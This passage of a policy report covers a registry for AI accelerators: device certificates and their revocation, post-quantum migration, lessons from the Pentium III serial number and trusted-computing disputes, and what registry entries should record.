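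For new accelerators, fingerprints therefore make most sense as a second check beside the device key. They could be more useful for V100s and A100s, which would otherwise have only their serial numbers. An inspector would have to take the first reading in person, because an owner enrolling old GPUs alone could submit readings from any machine. Alpay and Alpay's map showed one memory domain on a V100, two on an H200, and a delay of 30 clock cycles between the two dies of a B200, so it could also help the inspector detect a weaker GPU altered to report itself as a more powerful model.

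## Certifying, revoking and replacing chip identities

Attestation works only if the checker trusts the certificate for the chip's public key. The manufacturer that signs the certificate must decide how long it lasts, how to revoke it, and what to do if the key or its cryptographic algorithm is compromised.

### From the root to one chip

Manufacturers arrange certificate authorities in levels. A root authority signs certificates for a few product authorities, which sign certificates for factory authorities, which sign one for each chip. The root key can then stay locked away most of the time. If Nvidia instead signed every certificate with one key, every factory would need a copy, and a thief at any of them could certify fake chips of every kind. The authorities, rules and servers together form a public key infrastructure (PKI). Nvidia calls its own Nvidia Device Identity Services.

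Nvidia's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* shows part of this hierarchy. For the switch tray in the Vera Rubin rack, it lists a root, one product authority and four authorities below that. These four are numbered 01, 02, 10 and 17, and the gaps suggest there are probably others. The document also gives a hash of each certificate, so an inspector can confirm that a downloaded copy is genuine. For the GB200's switch tray, Nvidia says it keeps the product authority at headquarters, while authorities at the manufacturing facilities certify the devices made there.

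The five certificates that Gu and colleagues traced for Nvidia's GPUs follow the same pattern.

| Certificate | Who holds its private key | What a thief could do with that key |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nvidia | Create false authorities for any product under that root |
| Model | Nvidia | Create false factory authorities for that model |
| Provisioner | Probably a signing machine at a factory | Certify any number of false GPUs of that model |
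| Device identity | One GPU | Impersonate that GPU |
| Attestation | The same GPU, running particular firmware | Impersonate that GPU until its firmware changes |

The provisioner's key probably needs the closest monitoring. Factories use it all day, often on a contractor's premises, and a thief who stole it once could certify thousands of false chips.

### The life of a certificate

A chip gets its permanent certificate at the factory. According to Nvidia, its ConnectX-9 network card handles certificates much as the BlueField-3 does, and only the one written at the factory is both permanent and unique to the card. A registry should store the equivalent certificate for each accelerator. For the hypothetical consignment, Nvidia would send 8,160 certificates, and it should also report how many each factory authority signed, because a certificate with no matching package could belong to a scrapped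 chip or to a key that a thief created.

Certificates normally carry an expiry date. Nvidia signs reference values for a network card with a certificate that is valid for 15 years, from 2025 to the end of 2039, according to a decoded copy on the wiki of the IETF, the internet's main standards body. A website can renew its certificate automatically every few months, but a boxed accelerator can't. If device certificates lasted three years, a working spare unpacked in the fourth year would fail its check. The IEEE's standard for device identities, 802.1AR, therefore lets manufacturers issue certificates that never expire. That seems right for a registry, but it means the registry can't rely on expiry to remove old or compromised chips.

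Verifiers learn that a certificate has been revoked through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The verifier sends the certificate's serial number to a server, which returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown", as Nvidia's *API Documentation* describes. Nvidia's *Releases* dates the service to July 2023, when it covered the H100, and Nvidia added its switches in August 2024. A cloud company buying modules would make its first online check when it installs them, before it accepts delivery.

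Under the OCSP standard, a "good" response may mean only that the server has no record of revoking a certificate with that number, even if the manufacturer never issued one. A thief with a factory key could invent a number, so a custodian should ask Nvidia whether its server answers "good" for numbers it has never issued.

The buyer can also add a certificate of its own. The Open Compute Project is drafting a standard for this, with contributors from AMD, Nvidia, Google and Broadcom. It works as follows:

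1. The buyer sends the chip a fresh random number and asks for one of its public keys.
2. The chip returns the public key and the random number, and signs them with a key that the manufacturer's certificates already cover. The existing SPDM command lacks this signature, so the buyer can't be sure which device sent the key.
3. The buyer checks the signature and then signs a certificate for the public key with its own authority's key.
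4. The chip stores the new certificate in a spare slot and can present it in later checks.

A buyer that issues its own certificates for its chips has to trust Nvidia's certificates only on the day it does so. If someone steals a factory key a year later, the buyer's certificates for its existing chips are still sound. A registry gets similar protection by recording each chip's public key at enrolment, since it can look up the key in its own list.

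The draft also allows a chip to carry certificates from several owners. Under a treaty, a joint inspection body could use one of the certificate slots, so rival states would not depend permanently on an American company's root. This is some way off, because the draft still has blank sections on how to find a chip's keys and load a certificate, and it leaves out revocation. According to Nvidia's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the BlueField-3 accepts customers' certificates in extra slots. But Nvidia says the separate security chips in the GB200's switch tray accept only Nvidia's certificates. A custodian would have to ask whether its GPUs accept other owners' certificates.

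If an owner certifies a key that changes with the chip's firmware, the certificate stops working after a firmware update. The Open Compute Project calls this deactivation. Restoring the old firmware brings back the old key and makes the certificate valid again. To withdraw a certificate permanently, the owner needs an OCSP server or a revocation list, which is a signed file of withdrawn certificate numbers.

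Repairs rarely require revoking a certificate. If the manufacturer replaces a package, the new package comes with its own certificate, and the old package's certificate should stay valid until the manufacturer confirms that it has destroyed the old chip. If a chip comes back from repair with different owner-added random numbers, the owner must certify and register its new local identity key. When a chip is scrapped, the manufacturer should revoke its certificate, giving retirement as the reason, and the custodian should keep its registry entry. If anyone later uses the scrapped chip's key to answer a challenge, either the recycler didn't destroy the chip or someone copied the key.

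### Leaked keys, weak algorithms and missing chips

If one device key leaks, the manufacturer should revoke only that device's certificate and give key compromise as the reason. The GPU still works, and its owner may have done nothing wrong. On a chip designed like Caliptra, the owner could burn new random numbers into it and register the resulting key with an inspector present. Otherwise, the registry would have to rely on the chip's serial number and inspection visits.

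A leaked factory key is harder to deal with because revoking the factory's certificate also invalidates the certificates of all the genuine chips below it. Suppose one factory authority certified 3,160 of the consignment's packages in March and a thief copied its key in June. Revocation would make all 3,160 fail. But the custodian already has their public keys, so it can keep accepting those and refuse any key certified by that authority that it first sees after the theft. Nvidia would then use its factory records to issue new certificates to the chips it really made. This works only if someone can date the theft. Otherwise, every chip the authority ever certified needs another check, starting with those whose public keys reached the registry last.

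A weak signature algorithm affects every chip that uses it, and revocation offers little protection. The sample answer in Nvidia's OCSP documentation is signed with ECDSA P-384, a common elliptic-curve method, and so is the certificate of the server that sent it, so someone who could forge such signatures could also forge a "good" answer. The only lasting remedy is to replace the algorithm.

When a chip goes missing, its key is usually still secret and its certificate still accurate. The custodian should change the chip's status in the registry without revoking the certificate. If an inspector later finds the chip in another country, a valid signature will be the best proof of which chip it is.

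### Revocation as an export sanction

A government could order Nvidia to revoke the certificates of diverted chips. Certificates, which currently confirm that a key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip, would then also indicate that the chip is allowed to be where it is.

A hospital that rents a GPU and finds that the chip's certificate has been revoked needs to know whether someone may be able to read its data. It can't tell whether the cause was a leaked key or an export dispute without checking the reason given. According to Nvidia, its verifier reports the reason and gives a warning if the certificate is on hold, a form of revocation that the issuer can reverse. But many customers' software would probably treat any status other than "good" as a failure.

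Revoking certificates would also have little effect on most of the sanction's targets, because a chip can still compute without a valid certificate. A company that trains its own models on smuggled B200s has no reason to ask Nvidia whether they are genuine, so revocation would mainly affect cloud companies whose customers do ask. Those companies could avoid the penalty by issuing ownership certificates and telling customers to check against their own root certificate instead of Nvidia's. Foreign buyers would have good reason to do this anyway if Washington could revoke Nvidia's certificates.

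The custodian would do better to publish a separate signed status for each chip, such as "reported missing", and let governments decide the legal consequences. Suppliers could then refuse service to a chip listed as missing without anyone having to falsely declare its key unsafe.

### Offline chips and server failures

Nvidia's sample OCSP response, dated 11 September 2024, is valid for 24 hours. A verifier can reuse a response for that long, so a revocation may take a day to reach the verifier. The sample request also omits the optional random number (nonce) that would prove the response was fresh. Someone who controls the connection could therefore replay the last "good" response until it expired.

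If the server is down for longer, the registry should record "status not confirmed" and the date of the last valid response, and investigate only when a chip has stayed unconfirmed for, say, two weeks. If the custodian failed every chip whose status it couldn't confirm, a two-day outage during weekly checks spread evenly over seven days would produce about 2,300 false alarms among the 8,000 installed chips. Passing those chips would let anyone with a revoked chip hide the revocation by blocking the connection.

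The standard check fails in data centres with no internet connection because the status request times out. A local verifier also fails because it still relies on Nvidia's online services. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a product that keeps copies of the status answers and reference data on the customer's premises. In an export check, the owner would then control the machine that supplies the evidence. Nvidia signs the answers, so the owner can't alter them, but the verifier must still reject any that are too old.

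An inspector could carry a recent revocation list on a laptop to avoid using the owner's network. Even a list of all 8,160 chips would take up less than a megabyte. Nvidia already publishes revocation lists for some of its certificates, including the 15-year one.

### The Infineon flaw of 2017

In 2017 Matúš Nemec and colleagues, mostly at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, found that chips from the German company Infineon had been making weak keys for years. The keys used RSA, whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring the product of two large primes. The flaw was in Infineon's software, which chose primes that were much less random than their length suggested. Nemec and colleagues estimated that recovering the private key from a 1,024-bit public key would cost less than $100 in rented computing, and from a 2,048-bit key about $20,000 to $40,000. Anyone could also tell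 almost instantly from a public key whether it was weak.

The flaw affected smart cards and trusted platform modules (TPMs), the small security chips in many PCs. PC owners had to install firmware from their computer's manufacturer and then make new keys. Estonia's problem was more urgent because about 750,000 of its national identity cards contained the flawed software, and Estonians use the cards to sign contracts and vote online.

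The researchers told Infineon about the flaw in February 2017, but Estonia heard only at the end of August. Estonia closed its public directory of card certificates to make it harder for attackers to collect the public keys, and prepared an update that switched the cards to elliptic-curve keys. After the flaw became public in October, many cardholders tried to update at once and overloaded the servers. On the night of 3 November, the government suspended the certificates of cards that still had old keys. Cardholders could update online or at a police office until the end of March 2018, and nearly 500,000 cards had new certificates by then.

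Estonia avoided replacing most of the cards because the chips already supported a second algorithm and could generate a new key after manufacture. Cardholders also wanted to update because they needed the cards to work. The owner of a registered accelerator may not want to, particularly if an old, forgeable identity helps to hide a sale. Breaking a key would cost $20,000 to $40,000 at 2017 prices, about the price of one accelerator, so forging identities would already be close to worthwhile.

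Given how the flaw came to light, a custodian should test every public key for known weaknesses at enrolment, which would take seconds for 8,160 keys. It should also have an agreement with manufacturers to hear about flaws as soon as they do, because Estonia lost six months by hearing late.

### Can a key fixed at manufacture be replaced?

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their statement doesn't name the algorithms, so a custodian can't tell whether elliptic-curve signatures are affected. The companies describe no immediate threat to the public and say the US post-quantum standards, which NIST chose to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. Both are moving their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

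A company can update its servers in that time, but a B200's identity depends partly on code that nobody can change. The US National Security Agency had already urged faster migration three days earlier. It told operators of national security systems to identify which of their equipment they can't patch (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). New purchases for those systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. The agency also warned that some equipment installed today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*).

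Public documents show little post-quantum support in accelerators themselves.

| Hardware | Signature that proves identity | Post-quantum support |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell GPUs | Elliptic-curve, as far as Nvidia's published samples show | None announced |
| Nvidia GB200 switch tray | ECDSA P-384 for all five parts that sign | None listed |
| Caliptra, version 1 | ECDSA P-384 | Can check firmware signatures only |
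| Caliptra, version 2 | ECDSA P-384 and ML-DSA | Yes, for identity and firmware |
| OpenTitan, an open design that Google backs | Elliptic-curve | Can check firmware signatures only |

The switch tray's entry comes from Nvidia, whose documentation also shows the tray using SPDM 1.1. SPDM did not include post-quantum signatures until version 1.4. AMD and Google have published too little about their latest accelerators to fill in a row. A custodian should ask which version of a design is in the silicon, since "based on Caliptra" does not specify the version.

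The options for chips already in use depend on which signature an attacker could forge. A factory's signing machine signs each device certificate, so Nvidia could re-sign all 8,160 certificates with a post-quantum key and send them to the registry without touching a chip. That would stop attackers from forging certificates for chips that don't exist, but not from working out a real chip's private key from its public key. Hiding the public keys, as Estonia did, would only delay such attacks, because a GPU sends its certificate to any verifier that requests it.

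If elliptic-curve signatures were broken, the chip would need a new key. The random number in its fuses would stay secret, because it isn't tied to any one algorithm. New firmware could in principle derive a post-quantum key from the value it receives at start-up, and the chip could sign the new public key with its old private key. The custodian would have to collect these signatures before anyone could forge elliptic-curve signatures, because afterwards it couldn't tell a genuine new key from a false one.

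This repair has a further weakness in designs that follow DICE, because a firmware-derived key changes with each update and the only permanent key that can certify its replacement is the elliptic-curve key. An inspector would therefore have to witness every update after the break, which is hardly practical for 1,000 servers. Otherwise, the registry would have to treat these GPUs like V100s and rely mainly on serial numbers, fingerprints and visits.

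New chips are easier to protect. Stern (2026) gives a notional schedule in which an organization requires a quantum-resistant root of trust in everything it buys from the start, issues quantum-resistant credentials to new devices in year two, and begins to retire equipment it can't upgrade in year three. From year four, the organization considers switching off its old root. Stern warns that little will protect the organization until it revokes the old credentials or they expire, because an attacker can keep using them until then. The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) gives agencies until the end of 2030 to remove as much of the risk to federal systems as feasible. Accelerators that arrive this month could easily still be running then.

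The new algorithms may not last either. In the same week, Anthropic published results that weaken the mathematics behind ML-DSA, the signature scheme in Caliptra's second version. The method doesn't break ML-DSA in practice and, according to the joint statement, is unrelated to the undisclosed weaknesses. But Otto quotes Anthropic as "somewhat less confident" in the standard over the long run. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, another post-quantum signature scheme.

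Manufacturers could hedge by signing the longest-lived certificates with SLH-DSA, a NIST standard that relies only on hash functions. Its signatures are up to 49,856 bytes each, or about 407 megabytes for the consignment, which a registry can easily store. Signing with it is slow, so it suits a factory's signing machine better than the small security processor in a GPU. For the chip's own key, Caliptra's pairing of ML-DSA with an elliptic-curve signature is a sensible choice, provided that the registry requires both signatures at every check, so that an attacker would have to break both. Each registry entry should have room for several public keys, each with its algorithm and start and end dates, so that the custodian can stop accepting one key without losing the chip's history.

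## Limiting who can read a chip's identifier, after the Pentium III and trusted computing disputes

If an inspector can check a chip's identity, so can anyone else who can query the chip. PC makers have twice met strong opposition to such identities, first in 1999 over a serial number in Intel's Pentium III processor, and then from 2002 over the security chips in the "trusted computing" plans. Intel withdrew the serial number after little more than a year. The security chips are now in most PCs, and their designers found two ways for a chip to prove that it is genuine without revealing which chip it is.

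### The Pentium III serial number

In January 1999 Intel announced that each Pentium III would carry a permanent 96-bit serial number. The first 32 bits gave the processor type, and the other 64 differed from chip to chip. Any program could read the number with an ordinary processor instruction, without special permission. An Intel application note (1999) suggested uses such as checking website memberships, controlling access to files and tracking a company's computers. Intel also promoted the number as protection for online shopping, since a shop could refuse orders on a customer's account unless they came from that customer's PC. The note warned programmers not to assume that the number was unique, because a processor running outside its specified limits might report a wrong or duplicate one.

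The Pentium III's serial number proved little to a website, which could not check whether the PC had sent the real one. The cryptographer Schneier (1999), in *Intel's Processor ID*, compared it to a national identity card that shopkeepers may not look at, so they have to accept whatever number the customer recites. He saw only one good use for the number, which was to combat theft. Thieves were hijacking trucks full of processors, and a public database of stolen serial numbers would have made those processors very hard to sell, but Intel had said it would not pursue this use.

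Privacy groups feared that websites would collect the number and compare records to track a person across sites. Two of them, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Junkbusters, called for a boycott on 25 January. Four hours later Intel promised free software to switch the number off, and said it would be off by default in chips not yet made, according to AP's *Intel to change Pentium III due to privacy concerns* (1999). The groups replied that a website could still turn away anyone who kept the number hidden.

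The processor's own off switch lasted only until the next reset, so every PC started with the number readable unless something turned it off again. Intel recommended a Windows program that switched the number off during start-up and a setting in the BIOS, the software that runs before Windows, but it advised PC makers to leave the BIOS setting on. Gladman (1999) pointed out in *Report on the Intel Pentium III Processor Serial Number Feature* that any program the owner had installed could start before Intel's program and read the number.

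Software could also make the number readable again after it had been switched off. In February a programmer at the German magazine *c't* described a way to do this without the user's knowledge. According to Computerworld New Zealand, Intel answered that its program checked the setting every 15 seconds and that nobody had demonstrated the method. On 10 March the privacy company Zero-Knowledge Systems (1999) published a working demonstration in which a small program copied the number into a cookie, a file that websites can read, while Intel's software still showed the number as off.

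By then the dispute had reached the US Federal Trade Commission, which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices. Two more groups, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, asked it to halt Pentium III shipments at once, according to Tech Monitor. They also wanted it to stop PC makers from selling machines with the chip unless they had securely disabled the number. Intel could not disable the number alone because the PC makers controlled the setting, as Junkbusters complained in CNNfn's *Pentium III battle persists* (1999). IBM said it would disable the number in the BIOS, and by December new test versions of the Linux operating system disabled it at start-up, as Samuelson (1999) told other Linux developers.

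In Britain, Gladman, writing for the campaign group Cyber-Rights & Cyber-Liberties, thought that reading the number against an owner's wishes would almost certainly break the Computer Misuse Act. Gladman objected that Intel had decided for PC owners, without consulting them, which risks they should accept in return for which benefits, but did not object to a serial number in principle. Advisers to the European Parliament suggested asking US intelligence and police agencies what part they had played in creating the number, and considering a legal ban on such chips in Europeans' computers.

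China's Ministry of Information Industry told PC makers to disable the Pentium III's serial number. *The Wolf Has Come* (Cao, 1999), an article in the Chinese army's newspaper, reported that the ministry also barred government Pentium III machines from the internet, even with the number disabled. An Intel spokesman told Tech Monitor that, as far as he knew, the Chinese government would still buy the machines if the number was off.

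Intel left the serial number out of the Pentium 4, its next processor. An unnamed Intel source told McCullagh (2000), in *Intel Nixes Chip-Tracking ID*, that the benefits of the planned security features would not outweigh the damage to the company's reputation. Officially, Intel denied that privacy groups had forced the decision and said that security companies had not adopted the number. Microsoft said it had never used the number and knew of no software company that had, according to The Register's *So farewell then, Intel PSN* (2000). Both explanations are probably true, since hardly anyone outside Intel gained enough from the number to defend it.

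### Trusted computing

Intel said that newer technologies, such as those of the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA), would do the job better. This industry group later became the Trusted Computing Group. It designed the trusted platform module (TPM), the kind of chip that Infineon's 2017 flaw affected. A TPM creates and stores keys, and it records hashes of the software that a PC loads at start-up. It can also make a key available only when those hashes match earlier ones, so files encrypted with that key stay encrypted if a virus has altered the operating system.

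Microsoft announced a more ambitious plan, Palladium, in 2002. It would have added a protected area to Windows where programs could run out of reach of the PC's other software, including software the owner had installed.

The best-known critic of these plans was the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson. In *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003), he argued that they would transfer control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote its software. A film company could demand proof of what a PC was running before sending it a film. Word could encrypt documents so that no competing program could open them, and a court could order a banned document deleted from every PC. Anderson also described the Pentium III number as a first step towards the same goal.

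Safford (2002), in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA*, had answered an earlier version of these criticisms. Safford, an IBM researcher giving personal views, accused Anderson of treating TCPA, Palladium and copy protection as one thing. Safford argued that the TPM does not control what a PC runs, has no list of forbidden software, and can be switched off by the owner. In his view, it protects the owner's keys from viruses but was never designed to resist an attack by the owner, so it would be a poor tool for film companies enforcing copy protection.

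In the 2003 text, Anderson described the chip as a passive monitor, closer to Safford's account, but still disputed the value of the off switch. Programs and files that depended on the TPM would stop working when it was switched off, and Anderson expected that by 2008 losing them might be more than owners could bear.

*Trusted Computing* (2003), by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, called the architecture a misguided implementation of a valuable idea. It criticized remote attestation, the feature that proves to outsiders what software a PC is running, and proposed an "owner override" that would let an owner at the machine deliberately produce a false report. Attestation could still reveal a virus to the owner, but a company could no longer rely on it to dictate the owner's choice of software. A chip registry can't allow such an override, because the owner is the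 party most likely to have sold the chip.

### Proving that a chip is genuine without naming it

Every TPM has a permanent endorsement key, usually created at the factory, that uniquely identifies the PC. This could have brought back the Pentium III problem in a stronger form, because a TPM can prove that it holds its key. If a TPM used the endorsement key to vouch for its other keys, which *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (Camenisch, 2007) presents as the obvious solution, every website that asked for proof would see the same endorsement key. An owner could disable the key, as Safford recommended to anyone concerned about privacy, but could then no longer prove that the TPM was genuine.

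TCPA's answer was a privacy certificate authority, an intermediary between the PC and the websites that want proof. It works as follows:

1. The TPM creates a new key pair, the attestation identity key.
2. The PC sends the new public key to the authority, along with the manufacturer's certificate for the endorsement key.
3. The authority checks the manufacturer's certificate and signs a new one, which states only that the new key belongs to a genuine TPM.
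4. The authority encrypts the new certificate so that only the TPM with that endorsement key can decrypt it. Someone who has merely copied the manufacturer's certificate gets nothing useful.
5. The PC shows websites the new key and its certificate, and never shows them the endorsement key.

If the PC uses a different key for each website, two sites that compare records see unrelated keys. The authority, however, knows which endorsement key is behind each one and could tell the sites. Safford noted that users could choose their authority, or use a different one for each identity. But few organizations had a reason to run such a service, which must take part whenever a TPM needs a new certified key. IBM had never recorded the endorsement keys of its own chips, because no customer had asked it to.

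Direct anonymous attestation (DAA) avoids having to trust the intermediary to keep this secret. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The Trusted Computing Group added it to version 1.2 of the TPM. A simplified version has these steps:

1. The TPM chooses a secret number *f*, which never leaves the chip, and sends a disguised form of it to an issuer, such as the manufacturer.
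2. The issuer checks the endorsement key once, and then helps the TPM obtain three numbers *A*, *e* and *v* that fit the equation *A*^*e* × *R*^*f* × *S*^*v* = *Z* (mod *n*). Here *R*, *S*, *Z* and *n* are public and the same for every chip, and "mod *n*" means that both sides leave the same remainder when divided by *n*. Only the issuer can do this, because it alone knows the prime factors of *n*.
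3. When a website asks for proof, the TPM and the PC prove together that they know four numbers that fit the equation, without revealing them. The proof includes the website's nonce, so nobody can reuse it.

Each proof looks different, so neither the website nor the issuer can tell which TPM made it.

If a website needs to recognize returning customers, the TPM can add a pseudonym, *N* = *B*^*f* (mod *p*), where *p* is a public prime, *f* is the TPM's secret and *B* depends on the website's name. Suppose *p* is 23 and *f* is 6. A site with *B* = 2 always receives 18, the remainder when 2⁶ = 64 is divided by 23. A site with *B* = 3 always receives 16, the remainder when 3⁶ = 729 is divided by 23. Each site recognizes its own number on the next visit, but the two can't tell that 18 and 16 came from the same TPM. (Real primes have hundreds of digits, because the sites could work out *f* from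 numbers this small.) If an attacker extracts a TPM's secret and publishes it, every site can calculate the matching pseudonym and refuse it.

The table compares what other parties can learn from each method.

| Method | Two websites compare records | The certifying body helps them | Blocking a missing chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent key | They can link the chip's visits | Not needed | Anyone with a list can do it |
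| Privacy authority | They see unrelated keys | They can link the visits | The authority stops certifying new keys |
| DAA without a pseudonym | They see unrelated proofs | They still can't link the visits | Possible only if the chip's secret is known |
| DAA with a pseudonym for each site | They see unrelated pseudonyms | They still can't link the visits | Each site can block pseudonyms it has seen |

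DAA has been hard to get right. An issuer could tell chips apart by secretly giving each one different values of *R*, *S* and *Z*, so somebody has to check that all the chips received the same values. *One TPM to Bind Them All*, by Camenisch, Chen and colleagues, reports serious flaws in the DAA interfaces of TPM 2.0, the current version, and errors in the published proofs of its security.

### After TPMs reached most PCs

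Microsoft dropped most of Palladium within a few years, but Windows 11, released in 2021, requires a TPM. For most people the TPM protects the key to an encrypted disk or a login PIN, which is close to what Safford described. Courts do not use TPMs to delete documents from everyone's PC, and film companies mostly enforce copy protection through other hardware.

Anderson's prediction about the off switch has partly come true. Some online games will not run on Windows 11 without a TPM, a requirement meant to make cheating harder. Phones have similar hardware, and many banking apps will not run if attestation shows that the owner has modified the operating system. In 2023 Google proposed a comparable check for websites, then dropped it after protests.

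Objections to the endorsement key itself faded, probably because few outsiders see it. A web page can't read it, and a Windows program normally needs administrator rights. Windows PCs often get certificates for their attestation keys from a Microsoft service, which is in effect a privacy authority that the user did not choose. Direct anonymous attestation remains rare. Intel used a related scheme to attest its own processors, but closed the service that ran it in 2025 in favour of ordinary certificates.

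### How far the comparison holds for accelerators

A Pentium III usually sat in a PC used by one person or family, so its serial number could identify them. That was the main objection in 1999, and it has little force for a B200, which belongs to a company and may do work for thousands of people in a day. Registering a B200 is like registering a truck. The objection would still apply to gaming cards in home PCs.

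Cloud customers (tenants) are more exposed. A tenant who rents a whole GPU can usually read its UUID and serial number, and in confidential mode can also read the certificate for its permanent device identity key. Nvidia's design is therefore the linkable kind in the table's first row.

Suppose a drug company rents one B200 for a year and, to hide its plans, uses two accounts to buy data from two suppliers. Each supplier demands attestation before it releases the data. If the suppliers compared certificates, they would find the same chip behind both accounts. They could also mistake unrelated customers for one if a cloud company moved tenants between GPUs.

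Owners of AI chips have little more reason to defend a registry than PC buyers had to defend the Pentium III's serial number, because owners do the work and bear the risks while most of the benefits go to governments. Offering owners something useful, such as Schneier's check on whether a second-hand chip is stolen, would give them more reason to support it.

### Who may query, and who may refuse

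A tenant needs to know that a GPU is genuine and runs sound firmware, but seldom needs to know which GPU it is. The 8,000 installed chips in the made-up consignment could therefore give different information to different parties.

| Who asks | What they need to know | What the chip should provide |
|---|---|---|
| The custodian or an inspector | Which chip this is | A signature that leads back to the device identity key |
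| The cloud company | Which of its chips this is | The same signature, plus the serial number and UUID |
| A tenant, or a supplier who wants proof from the tenant | That the chip is genuine and its firmware is sound | A signature from a temporary key whose certificate doesn't name the chip |
| A tenant's program | Which of the rented GPUs to use | A local number that changes with each rental |

Intel's experience suggests that a utility running on the same machine is too weak to enforce these limits, so the chip's firmware should enforce them. The firmware could release the permanent identity only through the server's management controller, which the cloud company operates, or in reply to a request signed by the custodian. Nvidia would have to change its firmware, and perhaps its chips, to do this.

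Hiding a chip's identifier from tenants would stop them from reporting it when they suspect a problem. If the serial number were visible, a researcher renting a GPU from a suspicious provider could send it to the custodian, who might find that the chip should be in another country. Group signatures would hide the identifier from tenants but still allow such reports. As in DAA, many chips sign under one public key, but the holder of an "opening" key can identify which chip made a given signature. DAA's designers deliberately left this feature out to protect PC users. Group signatures seem a better fit than DAA for accelerators, because the researcher could send the custodian an anonymous signature to open, while suppliers comparing their records would learn nothing. Two bodies could each hold half of the opening key, so that neither could identify chips alone.

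An owner can always refuse a query by unplugging the machine, so the rules have to specify what happens after a refusal. Owners should be able to refuse suppliers and other outsiders without penalty, but an unexplained refusal to answer the custodian should lead to a visit. The Pentium III's serial number became readable again at every reset, so an accelerator should start with outside access to its permanent identity switched off, and that setting should survive a restart. The chip could also log all identity requests so that the cloud company can check who made them.

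Foreign buyers will worry about functions that the log doesn't show. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote shutdown features in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips contain back doors, but Chinese officials later discouraged companies from buying the H20. A device key can't locate a chip or switch it off, but a buyer can't confirm from outside that the chip has no hidden functions beyond the key. Publishing the code that handles identity requests, as the Caliptra project does, would let the buyer's engineers check part of this. If the manufacturer published the code before the sale, along with a list of who may send requests and why, that would also meet Gladman's objection.

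### Who may link the answers

The custodian must recognize each chip at every check to keep a register. Only the custodian and the chip's owner need to link that chip's responses over time, so the custodian could act as a privacy authority for the cloud company's tenants.

Each week the custodian would check every chip's device key and send the chip ten certificates for temporary keys, each confirming that the key belongs to a registered chip that nobody has reported missing. The cloud company would use a different certificate for each tenant. For 8,000 chips this comes to 80,000 certificates a week, or about eight a minute, which a single server could handle. Because chips would receive certificates in batches, the custodian would not learn when a tenant used one or for what. If a chip went missing, the custodian would stop sending it certificates and the last ones would expire within days,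 so Nvidia would not have to revoke anything.

Under a treaty, the states being inspected may not want a foreign custodian to identify their chips. DAA would let inspectors count the chips without identifying them. If every chip had to use the same *B* in its pseudonym, each would produce exactly one value of *N*, and the number of different values would equal the number of chips that answered. If someone had removed two modules from each of 100 servers in the consignment, the inspectors would count 7,800 pseudonyms instead of the expected 8,000. They could not tell which 200 chips were missing, but a treaty that limits totals might not require that. However, the DAA schemes in TPMs rely on RSA or elliptic curves, so anyone who broke those methods could fake extra chips to reach the expected count. A treaty registry would need a version that resists quantum computers, which the TPM standard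 does not yet include.

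## Deciding what each entry records and who may see it

A valid signature identifies one package, but the owner, the approved address and the export authorization have to come from the registry's entry for that package. A more detailed entry is more useful to investigators, but also to competitors and thieves.

### The fields

Huizenga's text would let the Commerce Department keep a record that includes "the location and current end-user" of each covered product. The department could require anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or guarding the products to supply the information. From the location and end-user alone, an inspector would know where to go, but not how to recognize the chip or whether anyone had already reported it missing.

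A workable minimum entry has seven fields. The table shows these, plus the six others in a full record, for one package in the made-up consignment. All the identifiers are invented.

| Field | Example | Minimal record | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | Package P-20417, module M-5083 | Yes | Finding the entry from a label or a software reading |
| Public-key hash | 32 bytes | Yes | Checking which chip signed an answer |
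| Product class | B200, exact version, 3A090.a | Yes | Deciding which rules apply |
| Parent | Server S-0112 | Yes | Finding the chip within a site |
| Owner | Company C-31 | Yes | Knowing who must account for the chip |
| Approved location | Site L-07 | Yes | Knowing where it should be |
| Status | In service | Yes | Knowing what its holder last reported |
| Seller | Nvidia | No | Tracing the previous link in the chain |
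| End user | Company C-31 | No | Checking use against the licence |
| Authorization number | Licence A-118 | No | Looking up the conditions of export |
| Last check | 4 June | No | Judging how fresh the entry is |
| Method of check | Signed answer from the chip | No | Judging how strong the check was |
| Evidence | The signed result | No | Letting an auditor repeat the check |

The entry needs only a hash of the chip's public key because the chip sends the full key with each answer. The custodian can keep the full keys in a separate file. Each key takes about 2,600 bytes for the strongest version of ML-DSA.

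The registry should also list companies and sites separately, and chip entries should refer to those lists by code. If a Chinese group bought the cloud company, the custodian would change one company record instead of 8,160 chip entries. Ownership matters because the November 2026 rule applies to customers whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also applies when a data centre starts serving such customers after the export, even if the chips' current holder took no part in the original sale.

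The rule adds up the computing power that these customers receive across "linked" data centres, which share work as if they were one. Its threshold equals about 333 B200s, so 42 of the consignment's 1,000 servers would together exceed it. Each site record should therefore list the sites linked to it. But the registry shouldn't name the tenants on each chip, because they may change every hour and the cloud company has good reason to keep them secret. A periodic declaration of the most computing power each group of linked sites supplied to customers of this kind would show whether the threshold had been exceeded, with far less data.

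Nvidia's attestation service returns a signed result in a standard format. The custodian could store this result as evidence for the last check, so that an auditor can verify the signature years later. The custodian should keep its own copy because Nvidia deletes the data it collects once it no longer needs them.

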